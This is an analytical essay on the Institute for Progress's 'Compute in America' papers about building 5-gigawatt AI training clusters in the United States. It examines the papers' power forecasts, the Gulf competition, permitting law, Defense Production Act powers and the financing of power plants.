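# Compute in America: the Institute for Progress plan for gigawatt-scale AI clusters in the United States

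## What is Compute in America, and why does it want the largest AI clusters built at home?

*Compute in America* is a three-part series of policy papers that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, published between June 2024 and February 2025. It covers the physical infrastructure behind artificial intelligence, including the chips, the buildings that house them and, above all, the electricity they use. The series predicts that the leading AI models of about 2030 will need computing sites that draw as much power as several nuclear reactors produce. It argues that the United States should be able to build those sites quickly and protect them against foreign spies.

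Brian Potter wrote Part I, *How to Build an AI Data Center*, which came out on 20 June 2024 and explains the engineering of the buildings. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two parts. Fist, a former machine-learning engineer, directs the Institute for Progress's work on emerging technology. Datta directs its infrastructure policy and also works for Employ America, an economic policy group. Part II, *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, which the institute published on 23 October 2024, estimates what future AI sites will require. Part III, *A Policy Playbook*, followed on 3 February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. Its summary ends with a request that the new administration issue an executive order.

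The Institute for Progress asks the federal government to set up "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build computing clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. The government would speed up permits, prioritize orders for scarce equipment such as gas turbines, and help finance new kinds of power plant, which private investors won't fund cheaply because the cost and timing are too uncertain. In return, the companies would have to secure their models against state-backed hackers. The zones could be on federal land, beside nuclear plants, at coal plants that are about to close, or in places promising for geothermal power. Gas would supply much of the early electricity, and newer nuclear and geothermal plants would take over as they mature.

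### Chips, clusters and power

An AI accelerator is a chip specialized for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A cluster is a group of connected accelerators that can work on a single job, even if they are in different buildings. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model on 55,000 TPUs spread over several data centers.

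People measure AI clusters by the power they draw. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 GPUs that drew about 30 megawatts (0.03 GW), about as much as 25,000 American households use. A 5 GW cluster would draw about 167 times as much.

Training creates a model. Thousands of accelerators process a vast body of data and regularly exchange results, so a fault in one part of the cluster holds up the rest. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. According to Fist and Datta, an inference job uses tens of accelerators, rather than the tens of thousands used in a training run, and can run on older chips. Inference benefits from being close to the user, because distance adds delay.

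A training run doesn't serve customers in real time and needs little contact with the internet, so a company can put a training cluster almost anywhere that has land, power, chips and people who can run it. Much of the series depends on this flexibility. The US government can steer clusters toward an old coal site or federal desert land, but Abu Dhabi can also bid for them.

The clusters also need power at all hours because the chips are so expensive. Fist and Datta put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per Nvidia H100, a GPU that was one generation old when they wrote. Spread over four years, that is $11,250 a year, and electricity adds only about 5 percent. Leaving a chip idle when the wind drops therefore wastes far more money than running it would cost. For this reason, *Compute in America* calls for firm power, meaning electricity that is available around the clock in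 any weather. Gas, nuclear and geothermal plants provide it, but solar and wind farms need enough batteries to do so. Firm power is different from behind-the-meter power, which the customer generates on its own site to avoid waiting years for the public grid to deliver it.

### The case for American soil

Concern about theft shapes the plan. A leading model costs an enormous amount to train, but a thief who copies it can run it fairly cheaply. Fist and Datta expect China in particular to try. They argue that such attempts are more likely to fail in the United States, because its intelligence agencies have more money and expertise than those of other countries and have the power to respond to attacks on American territory. American systems can still be breached, however. Part II recounts how hackers linked to the Chinese government obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft and used it to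 get the emails of senior US officials. Building in the United States reduces the risk at best, so the plan also adds security requirements.

Compute in America also argues that if companies train the most powerful models abroad, the US government will have less say over how the companies develop them and who gets to use the models' dangerous capabilities. This seems right as far as ordinary law goes, since US regulators can inspect a building in Texas but need permission to inspect one in Abu Dhabi. But Washington also controls the export of advanced chips and can attach conditions to a sale, which weakens the argument somewhat.

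The economic argument is less precise. Fist and Datta write that whoever can build and use the biggest data centers will capture much of the value of AI. This conflates a company's nationality with the location of its machines. Microsoft would remain an American company if it trained its models in the Gulf, and its shareholders would still collect the profits. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) are more exact in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write that the host country gets construction spending, jobs at the site and tax revenue. They add that hosting the most demanding work may attract researchers, whose discoveries then attract more investment. If that happens, the host country would capture much of AI's value, but slowly and less surely than the series implies.

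### The pull of the Gulf

Fist and Datta feared that American companies would run short of power at home and build in countries that offered it. They named Brazil as one possible location, since the data center firm Scala had proposed a campus of about 5 GW there, but the Persian Gulf worried them more. Gulf states have abundant fossil fuel, and their sovereign wealth funds can pay the upfront cost of construction. Microsoft had already invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company backed by the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the asset manager BlackRock was launching a $30 billion infrastructure fund with an Emirati state investor.

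Within four months of Part III, a project very like the feared one was being planned. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Egan (2025) describes the terms in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The Emirati agreement includes plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and would let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi agreement covers more than $80 billion of investment between companies in the two countries. IFP's target cluster would hold around a million accelerators, so two years of Emirati imports could fill one if they all went to a single site.

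The fear was well founded, but Compute in America did not foresee that the US government would come to support the Gulf buildout. It expected companies to move abroad for lack of power, with US export controls slowing them down. The Playbook listed the "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025, which capped the number of chips that many foreign data centers could receive, as one reason for companies to stay at home. By July, the government had rescinded the rule, Egan reported. In November 2025, Washington approved a sale of AI chips to the Middle East, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the AI Now Institute.

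The available figures do not suggest that the frontier of AI has moved to the Gulf, but they are weak evidence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. The Gulf deals were made that same month, so the figure is only a baseline for judging their effect. The group's financial model comparing data centers in ten countries is more useful. In its standard scenario, the UAE ranks first and the United States second, with a gap of about 3.5 percent in the value of a project over its life. Emirati projects take around 22 months from approval to running chips, and American ones take 24.

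The model's results also suggest that cheap energy matters less to the Gulf's appeal than is usually assumed. For a 100-megawatt American data center, a year's delay costs about $550 million, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that speed matters most and that cheap energy is secondary. Fist and Datta's own estimate that power adds only 5 percent to the cost of the hardware supports the same conclusion, yet they described the Gulf's cheap fuel as a main part of its appeal. They also hoped that clean firm power in America would draw companies home, because most of the big builders had promised to decarbonize by 2030. By 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues thought those promises looked shakier. The model's results may not apply to frontier training, because a 100-megawatt site is too small for it, and a company that wants 5 GW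 in one place may rank countries differently.

The standard scenario also leaves out the effects of war. In March 2026 Iran struck two data centers in the UAE from the air and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belong to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Iran's military has also publicly threatened Stargate UAE, OpenAI's project there. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues reran their model with a six-month delay, more expensive construction and war insurance, the UAE fell 1.7 percent behind the United States. With a one-year delay and even higher costs, it fell to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind. They stress that good data on the war's effects are scarce. Even so, the strikes support IFP's preference for American sites. IFP had written mainly about hackers and had made little of the risk of physical attack.

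### Building with allies

Neither Egan nor the Carnegie paper recommends building everything in America in response to the Gulf. Egan, whose think tank also has Fist as an adjunct senior fellow, proposes dividing the work by capability. The most advanced training would stay in the United States and its closest allies. Other partners would get "subfrontier" computing power, enough to run useful services but not to overtake the leaders. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would remain partners if they accepted safeguards, partly to stop them from passing the United States in total capacity. Australia and the United Kingdom, which already belong to the AUKUS security pact with Washington, would become trusted partners in frontier AI, relieving bottlenecks in the United States.

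Phillips-Robins and colleagues want to build in a wider group of countries, a loose coalition of democracies that could draw on Canada's hydroelectric power, Australia's sun and possibly India's fast-growing grid. They believe the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone, because its grid is adding power too slowly and local opposition to data centers is growing. Many countries also require companies to process certain data within their borders, and some future services, such as industrial robots, will need computing nearby because they tolerate little delay. They would work with the Gulf states too, but warn against depending heavily on them because they have close ties to China and sit in a volatile region.

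Much of this is compatible with the series. Data laws and network delay mostly affect where inference happens, and Fist and Datta always expected inference to stay near its users. When IFP launched the series, it said America could "hardly expect to control 100% of the AI market". *America's AI Exports Program*, which IFP published in March 2026, advises the government on which AI products to promote abroad and which countries to approach first. All three groups of authors also want faster construction at home, and none wants an authoritarian state to host the leading AI clusters.

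They disagree about where to build the largest training clusters. Fist and Datta want them in the United States. Egan would allow some in Britain or Australia, and the Carnegie proposal would spread computing power across allied territory so that no single attack or political reversal could cripple it. The risk of theft is an argument against both alternatives, because each additional host country brings staff, suppliers and networks that American agencies cannot police directly. This objection is weaker against Egan's proposal, since Britain and Australia already share intelligence closely with Washington. IFP also wants federal help in financing power plants, whereas the Carnegie proposal would generally keep scarce public funds out of such a profitable industry and offer faster approvals instead.

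The Carnegie figures give allied countries no advantage in speed. A project takes an estimated 34 months in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, and Australia had no publicly known major AI site in operation in mid-2026. A company that wanted to build quickly would still choose Texas. But if American projects slipped by a year, the United States would drop to fifth in the ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Allied sites therefore seem more useful as a backup in case American projects are delayed than as a faster way to build the same clusters. In October 2024 Fist and Datta thought such delay likely and warned that most training might have to happen abroad unless the United States added power faster.

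## Why five gigawatts, and was power the obstacle the authors expected?

### From more compute to a bigger cluster

The 5 GW target starts from the growth in training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Compute for the most demanding models had grown about fivefold a year for 15 years, and Fist and Datta expected that growth to continue until 2030. A company can increase compute by connecting more chips, getting more useful work out of each chip, or training for longer. OpenAI relied heavily on the last two for GPT-4, which took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 on a cluster only six times as fast. The run lasted 95 days instead of 15 and used a larger share of the chips' capacity.

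Companies have little room left to increase training compute by using chips more efficiently or running them for longer. Good operators already got about 40 percent of the theoretical maximum out of their chips, so even perfect use would multiply compute by only 2.5. A training run could last about 14 months, 4.4 times as long as GPT-4's, but beyond that a company would do better to start later on better hardware. Together, these gains would multiply compute by 11, enough for about 18 months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. After that, the cluster itself has to grow. Fist and Datta projected that the largest cluster would go from around 100,000 accelerators in 2024 to a million or more in 2030.

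The step from a million accelerators to 5 GW is harder to follow. It implies 5,000 watts per accelerator. According to the appendix to Part II, an H100 needs about 1,330 watts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so a million of them would draw about 1.3 GW. Newer chips use more power, but it isn't clear that they use four times as much. The 5 GW figure seems to come mainly from press reports about a supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning for 2028.

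Other estimates are near 5 GW or higher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, found that the power demand of the largest training runs had grown 2.2-fold a year and passed 100 megawatts. Power grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more calculations per watt and runs have become longer. If the largest run drew 100 megawatts in 2025, the same growth would take it to about 5.2 GW in 2030. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, forecast more than 4 GW, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) gives a range of 4 to 16 GW, and Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) gives 10 GW.

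All these forecasts extrapolate the size of a single training run, which may be the wrong quantity to use. Ostrovsky reports that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run used less than a quarter of research and development compute. Most of the rest went to experiments and models the companies never released. A company could easily fill a 5 GW site with such work, but it would have less reason to put it all in one place.

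### The 130 GW forecast

Part II also has a forecast for the whole world, in which AI data centers need 130 GW more power in 2030 than in 2024, when they used around 10 GW. Fist and Datta built it up from chip production:

- Manufacturers shipped 4.8 million accelerators in 2023, of which 3.85 million were GPUs and 965,000 were Google's TPUs.
- Production grows by 50 percent a year, in line with a forecast by TSMC, the company that makes most of the chips.
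- Operators retire a quarter of their accelerators each year.
- A GPU with its share of the server uses 1,020 watts on average, and a TPU uses 277.
- Cooling and other overheads multiply the total by 1.3.

With this mix of chips, the average accelerator draws about 1,130 watts, overheads included. The natural way to count the chips in use is then:

stock this year = 0.75 × last year's stock + this year's production

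If the count begins with the chips made in 2023, the stock rises from 10.8 million in 2024 to about 163 million in 2030. That adds roughly 170 GW of demand, not 130. The published figure does come out if operators also scrap a quarter of each year's new chips in the year they buy them:

stock this year = 0.75 × (last year's stock + this year's production)

This may be what Fist and Datta did, though it makes little sense for hardware they expected to last four years. Their production figures are also inconsistent. In the main text, they project that factories will make around 40 million accelerators a year by 2030, but 4.8 million growing by 50 percent a year for seven years comes to 82 million. Reaching 40 million would take growth of about 35 percent a year, which would reduce the 170 GW to about 90 GW.

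Fist and Datta compared their estimate of 130 GW with four others. They calculated that it would drop to 105 GW if overheads fell steadily from 1.3 to 1.05. Figures from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that had surveyed more than 3,500 data centers, gave 90 GW by 2028, or 78 GW with the same savings on overheads. SemiAnalysis expected faster growth than Fist and Datta, whose method gives only about 50 GW over the four years to 2028. Goldman Sachs had by far the lowest estimate, at 20 GW by 2030. Its analysts worked from forecasts of server shipments and assumed that servers would become more efficient every year.

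Fist and Datta expected American supply to grow by only 30 GW and put the growth in world demand at 60 to 330 percent of that. Goldman's 20 GW is about two-thirds of 30 GW, but 130 GW is 433 percent of it, so the top of their range is too low on their own numbers. The larger problem is that the 30 GW came from a 2021 US Energy Information Administration outlook, which predates ChatGPT and the rush to build data centers. Their conclusion that most new capacity would have to go abroad holds only if American supply kept to that forecast while demand grew rapidly.

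AI power demand has so far exceeded Fist and Datta's forecast. By the last quarter of 2025, AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Roughly all the growth Goldman had forecast through 2030 had already happened. Epoch counts what the sites could draw at their peak, while Fist and Datta estimated average use, so the two series don't match exactly. But even at 80 percent of capacity, average use would be about 24 GW, and the method behind the 130 GW forecast gives only 16 GW for 2025.

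### Why speed matters more than the price of power

Fist and Datta's estimate that electricity adds 5 percent to the cost of the hardware comes from a footnote in the Playbook. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. It averages 80 percent of that, but overheads add a quarter, which brings the figure back to 700 watts. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity costs:

0.7 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.09 = $552

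The hardware costs $11,250 a year, so power costs 4.9 percent as much. That figure leaves out the rest of the server, which the appendix to Part II counts. With the server included, peak power is 1,275 watts per chip and the yearly power bill is about $1,000, or 9 percent of the hardware cost. That is closer to Epoch AI's estimate that chips in leading data centers cost roughly ten times as much as power.

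Even at the higher figure, doubled electricity prices for a year cost only about as much as a month's delay, because an idle H100 loses about $31 a day. So a company in a hurry can reasonably choose a less efficient power plant if it can get one quickly.

### Which power plants could be ready in time

A new transmission line in the United States took ten years on average, and developers typically withdrew more than 70 percent of the power projects waiting for a grid connection. Fist and Datta therefore recommended that companies generate power on their own sites, and they compared the options mainly by how long each takes to build. The table combines their figures with Epoch AI's figures for small gas turbines. A combined-cycle plant also makes electricity from its turbine's waste heat.

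| Source | Time to build | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Existing nuclear plants | Almost none, since the plant is already running | Little capacity to spare; other customers fear higher bills |
| Gas, small turbines | 18 to 24 months | Less efficient, and sometimes over 50 percent more expensive |
| Gas, combined-cycle | Three to four years | Turbine orders; emissions |
| New large reactors | Just under five years at best in China; over 14 for Vogtle, the latest US plant | Would open around 2030 at the earliest |
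| Small modular reactors | Nine years for China's first, 11 for Russia's | None running in the United States |
| Next-generation geothermal | No record at large scale | Unproven beyond small pilots |

Existing nuclear plants are the quickest source of power, but using them adds nothing to the national supply. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside one of its data centers, and rival utilities challenged the deal, arguing that everyone else would pay more. That leaves gas for the first few years. But a gas plant can take nearly 20 years to pay for itself, while AI chips last about four, so a data center's owner could switch to a cheaper source several times in that period.

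Fist and Datta were most hopeful about geothermal power. New designs use drilling methods from the oil and gas industry to fracture hot rock and pump water through it. In the Playbook's example, one well sends cold water down, two bring hot water up, and each such triplet generates 10 megawatts. A 5 GW cluster would need 500 triplets, or 1,500 wells. American oil and gas companies had drilled far more than that in each of the five main shale regions over the previous five years. At 10 megawatts per triplet, the wells of all five regions together would have been enough for 130 GW of geothermal power.

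The example shows that the country has enough rigs and crews, but not that the rock will yield 10 megawatts per triplet at site after site, or that anyone will finance 500 triplets before a large plant has run for a few years. When Fist and Datta wrote, the leading American project produced 3.5 megawatts, and a 5 GW site would need about 1,400 times as much. Epoch AI found startups promising hundreds of megawatts by 2028 and thought 40 GW plausible by 2035. At that pace, geothermal would power later clusters rather than the ones in the plan.

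### American clusters in late 2026

No American data center was close to 5 GW by late 2026. The largest that Epoch AI tracks is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has 1,246 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment alone. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has 824. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, so the whole Colossus 2 site could draw between 1.5 and 1.9 GW. Epoch bases its estimates on satellite images and permits, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

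The sites under construction don't reach 5 GW either. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin as the biggest, at 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028. A 5 GW site could still be running by 2030, because companies have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that rate it would reach 5 GW in the middle of 2028. But nobody had started building a 5 GW site by November 2026, so growth will probably slow before reaching that size.

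Fist and Datta allowed a cluster to spread over several campuses. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate project to exceed 9 GW by 2029 across seven American sites. Its researchers have also sketched a 10 GW training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but they expect developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

Compute in America also forecast a cluster of a million accelerators. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, so a newer chip counts as several H100s. By that measure, Colossus 2 passed one million in mid-2026 and had reached almost 1.5 million by November, though it has fewer physical chips. If the purpose of the forecast cluster was to provide the computing power of a million H100s, Colossus 2 did so about four years early with roughly a quarter of the electricity.

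The clusters have also stayed in the United States. The five largest in Epoch's database are all American, and Epoch expects only one foreign site, Stargate UAE, to reach a similar scale by 2028. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

Companies managed this largely with the on-site gas that Fist and Datta had recommended. Stargate Abilene runs on gas, and Meta chose gas for its Hyperion site. Musk's company rented turbines before it had a grid connection, started some before it had permits, and took apart a foreign power plant to ship it to America. Ostrovsky reports that the company got a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days. The rush also exposed neighbors to more pollution, as levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in the surrounding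 parts of Memphis.

### Power, chips or money

Power has held up some projects. The Information reports that electricity for the most ambitious sites is arriving much more slowly than the companies had suggested. According to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, nearly half of the 12 GW of American data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. The wait for a transformer had grown from about two years to four or five, and the utility AEP Ohio had stopped connecting new data centers. That share includes both delayed and cancelled projects, so it gives little indication of how much capacity the country lost for good.

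The big regional grids are short of power too. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the Texas grid operator forecasts it won't meet demand in the summer of 2028. In 2025, PJM, which runs the largest American grid, failed to buy enough generating capacity for future years.

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that power would delay American data centers by months rather than years. Its researchers expected AI to need 30 to 80 GW in the United States by 2030, and examined whether the country could supply 100 GW. They think American power supply stayed flat for decades because demand did, and point out that real electricity prices barely changed. Prices now support that view less well. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose by 76 percent in the year to early 2026, and that data centers caused up to a quarter of the rise.

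Much of the disagreement is about gas turbines. The Playbook described GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, as "reportedly sold out beyond 2030", based largely on a social media post. According to Epoch, GE Vernova said its backlog ran into 2028 and that data centers made up only a small part of it. The company planned to make 24 GW of turbines a year by 2028, and its rival Siemens planned to make more than 30. Together the two should produce over 200 GW by 2030, but only 20 to 40 percent of their revenue comes from the United States. If American buyers keep that share, they will get 40 to 80 GW, and data centers will have to compete with other American buyers for those turbines.

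Solar power is stronger evidence against Fist and Datta's supply forecast. The United States installed 40 GW of it in 2024. Epoch counts only a fifth of that, or 8 GW, as useful to data centers because of nights and clouds. Even so, five more years at the same rate would add 40 GW of useful power, more than Fist and Datta expected from all sources combined.

The largest item on Epoch's list requires no new power plants. Grid operators build for the hottest afternoons of the year, so they have power to spare most of the time. If data centers cut their use by 0.25 percent over a year, in partial reductions spread across about 85 hours, the grid could take on 76 GW more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* cites a Duke University estimate of roughly 100 GW. The expense of idle chips is a poor reason to refuse, since 0.25 percent of an H100's yearly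 cost is $28. The practical difficulty is that operators must be able to throttle thousands of chips on request, grid companies must trust them to do it, and nobody has tried it on anything like this scale. When PJM proposed rules that could have forced data centers to cut their use in emergencies, the technology companies objected.

Money had not become the main limit by late 2026, though it was getting tighter. A 5 GW site would cost around $150 billion at the typical price in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In June 2026, investment by the five biggest American builders was on course to exceed what their businesses brought in by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch's study of Anthropic's finances still found that a lack of funding was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the leading companies.

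Chips are the stronger rival explanation. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, large cloud companies would spend even more in 2026 if they could get enough advanced processors and memory. By this account, data center power was one of the earlier constraints, and the industry now faces a shortage of chips instead. That weakens the claim that electricity limits how fast AI can grow. It does less to weaken the case for building power plants in America, because a chip shortage affects every country and a power shortage affects only some. When chips are scarce, companies have good reason to send them wherever power is ready first, so even a few months' delay in getting power could influence where they build.

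## How would a Special Compute Zone work?

Suppose a company wants to build a 5 GW cluster in Utah, on federal land beside a coal plant that is about to close. The cluster would run on gas at first and add geothermal wells and small nuclear reactors later. *Compute in America* proposes that the president appoint an "AI data center czar", who would be the company's main contact in Washington. Fist and Datta want someone who understands energy projects and has worked in both government and business. The czar would coordinate the departments of Energy, Defense and the Interior, because each controls some of the land, money or permits the project needs.

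### Finding a site

The czar would begin by reviewing land that suits large clusters. Federal land is attractive because local governments have less control over it, and old power plant sites are attractive because they already have grid connections. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the plan, Fist argues that the government should concentrate on particular places because fewer parties have to agree and companies can share the cost of electrical infrastructure.

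The coal plant itself would supply only a small part of the power. Fist and Datta counted 74 American coal plants due to retire by the end of 2029, with a combined capacity of 35 GW. They average about 470 MW each, less than a tenth of what the cluster needs.

If some of the land is private, the Energy Department could acquire it under the Atomic Energy Act, by compulsory purchase if necessary. The purchase has to serve the act's purposes, which are mainly nuclear. The department could probably justify taking land for a reactor, but it would have a much harder time justifying it for a data center.

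### Getting turbines sooner

To get around the queue for gas turbines, the plan relies on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Title I of the act lets him put some orders ahead of others. If the Utah order had priority, the manufacturer would have to fill it before its ordinary commercial contracts. The same power covers transformers, switchgear and the steel in transformer cores.

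The cluster's 5 GW of turbines would be about a fifth of what GE Vernova plans to make in 2028. A priority order doesn't create more turbines, so other customers would wait longer, including utilities that need new plants for homes and factories. The Playbook has no rule for deciding who should wait.

The law also requires the president to find that the equipment is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Turbines could plausibly count as scarce, but their link to defense is weaker when a private company wants them to train a commercial model. Fist and Datta reply that the military increasingly depends on commercial AI, and that the act's definition of national defense includes energy production.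 Grabow (2026) objects to such broad uses of the act in *The Defense Production Act*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, arguing that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider definition of defense to subsidize industries they favor.

The act is also temporary, and the latest stopgap spending law keeps it in force only through December 11, 2026, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

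A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act until September 2031 but would allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, so he might still be able to issue them. A later president could end that emergency while the turbines were still on order.

### The cost of uncertainty

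Investors demand a higher return when they can't predict what a project will cost or when it will open. Fist and Datta call this the cost of uncertainty, and it can add a lot to the price of power. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion and has 20 years to pay its investors back. If they accept a return of 8 percent, it must earn about $102 million a year after running costs. If they want 15 percent, the same plant must earn about $160 million a year.

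A new kind of power plant usually needs shareholders, lenders and a customer who promises to buy the power, and each is reluctant to commit before the others. NuScale, the first company to get American approval for a small modular reactor design, lost its first project to this problem. It planned six reactors for a group of utilities in Utah, which initially agreed to buy 26 percent of the power at $59 per megawatt-hour. (The Playbook prints the prices per kilowatt-hour, which would make them a thousand times higher.) Material prices and interest rates then rose, and NuScale asked the utilities to take 80 percent at $89. They refused, and the project collapsed despite $1.4 billion in government funding, as Part II recounts.

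An AI company could easily have afforded the increase. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 11,200 kilowatt-hours a year. An extra $30 per megawatt-hour would add roughly $335 to its annual cost, or 3 percent of what the hardware costs. But a promise to pay more for electricity doesn't protect the developer if construction costs rise again, because the customer pays nothing until the plant runs. Fist and Datta therefore want technology companies to invest at the start. Amazon has done this by putting $500 million into the reactor developer X-energy, as well as agreeing to buy power.

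The government would share the remaining risk through loans. Title III of the DPA allows them, but under the U.S. Code (2023), Congress must provide the budget first and the borrower must put up security worth at least 20 percent of the loan. In July 2025 Congress gave the DPA $1 billion, which the administration has mostly steered toward fossil fuel and grid projects, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Federal budget rules count only a loan's expected losses, so if the government expected to lose 10 percent, $1 billion could support $10 billion of lending. The same budget would support less lending for riskier technology, which the plan is meant to finance.

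The Energy Department has a much larger program, Section 1706, for reusing old energy sites. It could guarantee up to $250 billion in loans when the Playbook came out. The budget law of July 2025 removed the program's emissions condition, which makes it easier to finance a gas plant at the Utah site.

It is less clear why taxpayers should take this risk for some of the world's richest companies. The Playbook describes the companies as having plentiful cash, but Datta said in a May 2025 talk that they couldn't necessarily be expected to finance the power plants alone. Public loans are easier to defend if they help prove a reactor design that other customers can then buy for less.

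### Releasing loan money before the review ends

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before approving them. It applies to projects that use federal land or money, and the Utah cluster would use both. The most demanding review is an environmental impact statement. Those completed in 2012 took 4.6 years on average, though Congress set a two-year limit in 2023. A categorical exclusion covers types of action that an agency has already found to have no significant effect, and the Energy Department typically processes one in a day or two.

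NEPA delays loans as well as construction. A reactor developer may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, site studies and licensing before it receives any federal loan money. The Energy Department can't release the money until the NEPA review is complete, which effectively means waiting for the nuclear regulator. If the regulator takes too long or the project fails, the developer bears the whole loss.

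Fist and Datta propose a categorical exclusion for work that barely affects the environment, such as drawing up plans or ordering parts. The department could then pay out the loan in stages as the project reached agreed milestones. The departments of Agriculture and the Interior already exclude some routine financial transactions.

This is the plan's most cautious legal proposal and probably its soundest, because paying engineers to design a reactor doesn't cause pollution. But taxpayers would lose money if regulators later rejected the project. Opponents could also argue that a department with hundreds of millions of dollars already at stake won't judge the environmental review fairly.

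### How much environmental law could the president set aside?

Title III loans can be made "without regard to the limitations of existing law". In the Playbook, Fist and Datta say they think this probably lets agencies skip NEPA, and might even override state environmental rules and local zoning. They concede that this would be a change, because DPA projects have so far needed NEPA reviews.

The wording gives them some support. Congress listed one law that still applies, a ban on spending money it hasn't appropriated, which could imply that other laws don't. But the clause concerns how the government makes loans. The matching clause for purchases, in the U.S. Code (2016), also mentions quantities, contract terms and advance payments, so it reads more like an exemption from ordinary purchasing rules than from environmental law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Permitting EOs,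 Vol. 2* also notes that the DPA doesn't explicitly let agencies override environmental laws.

The argument is stronger for NEPA than for zoning. A clause about lending could conceivably cover NEPA, because NEPA binds the agency that makes the loan. But zoning binds the company that builds, and courts usually expect Congress to be explicit before they let federal law override local control over land. The Utah company would be unwise to rely on this clause if the county refused permission to build on private land.

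Other shortcuts in the Playbook rely on White House regulations that no longer exist. One regulation let agencies make special arrangements in an emergency, as the Defense Department did during the 1990 Gulf War. Another let them keep classified parts of a review secret. Trump revoked the 1977 executive order behind the regulations, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *NEPA, Permitting and Energy Roundup #2* noted, and the White House removed the regulations in April 2025. Agencies now follow their own procedures, so the czar would have to find an equivalent power at each one.

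Even where such powers exist, a commercial cluster that takes years to build is hard to justify as an emergency. The Playbook cites the Foundation for American Innovation's *So You Want to Ignore an Environmental Law* on legal exemptions. The scenario in that essay is a government-led AI program that has to expand quickly, perhaps in less than a year, to counter China.

The secrecy argument fits AI data centers even less well. Fist and Datta rely on *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court case about a Navy site that could store nuclear weapons. The Navy could not reveal whether it kept any there, so the court could not examine whether it had followed NEPA. A 5 GW campus would be visible in satellite images, and its owner would probably announce it to investors.

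The Endangered Species Act has a clearer exemption. A federal committee must exempt a project if the Secretary of Defense finds that national security requires it. On March 31, 2026, the committee met for the first time in over 30 years and exempted oil and gas activity across the Gulf of Mexico on that basis. The exemption doesn't keep a project out of court, though. Opponents of the Gulf exemption sued immediately, according to *Gas, the Gulf, and the "God Squad"* (2026), a discussion in the Environmental Law Reporter.

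The company may no longer need such drastic measures. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a May 2025 case about an oil railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on what a NEPA review should cover. It also ruled that agencies needn't study the effects of separate projects. Environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen NEPA cases at the Supreme Court, according to *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta* (Lazarus, 2025). The July 2025 budget law lets developers pay extra for a review with a deadline of a year or less.

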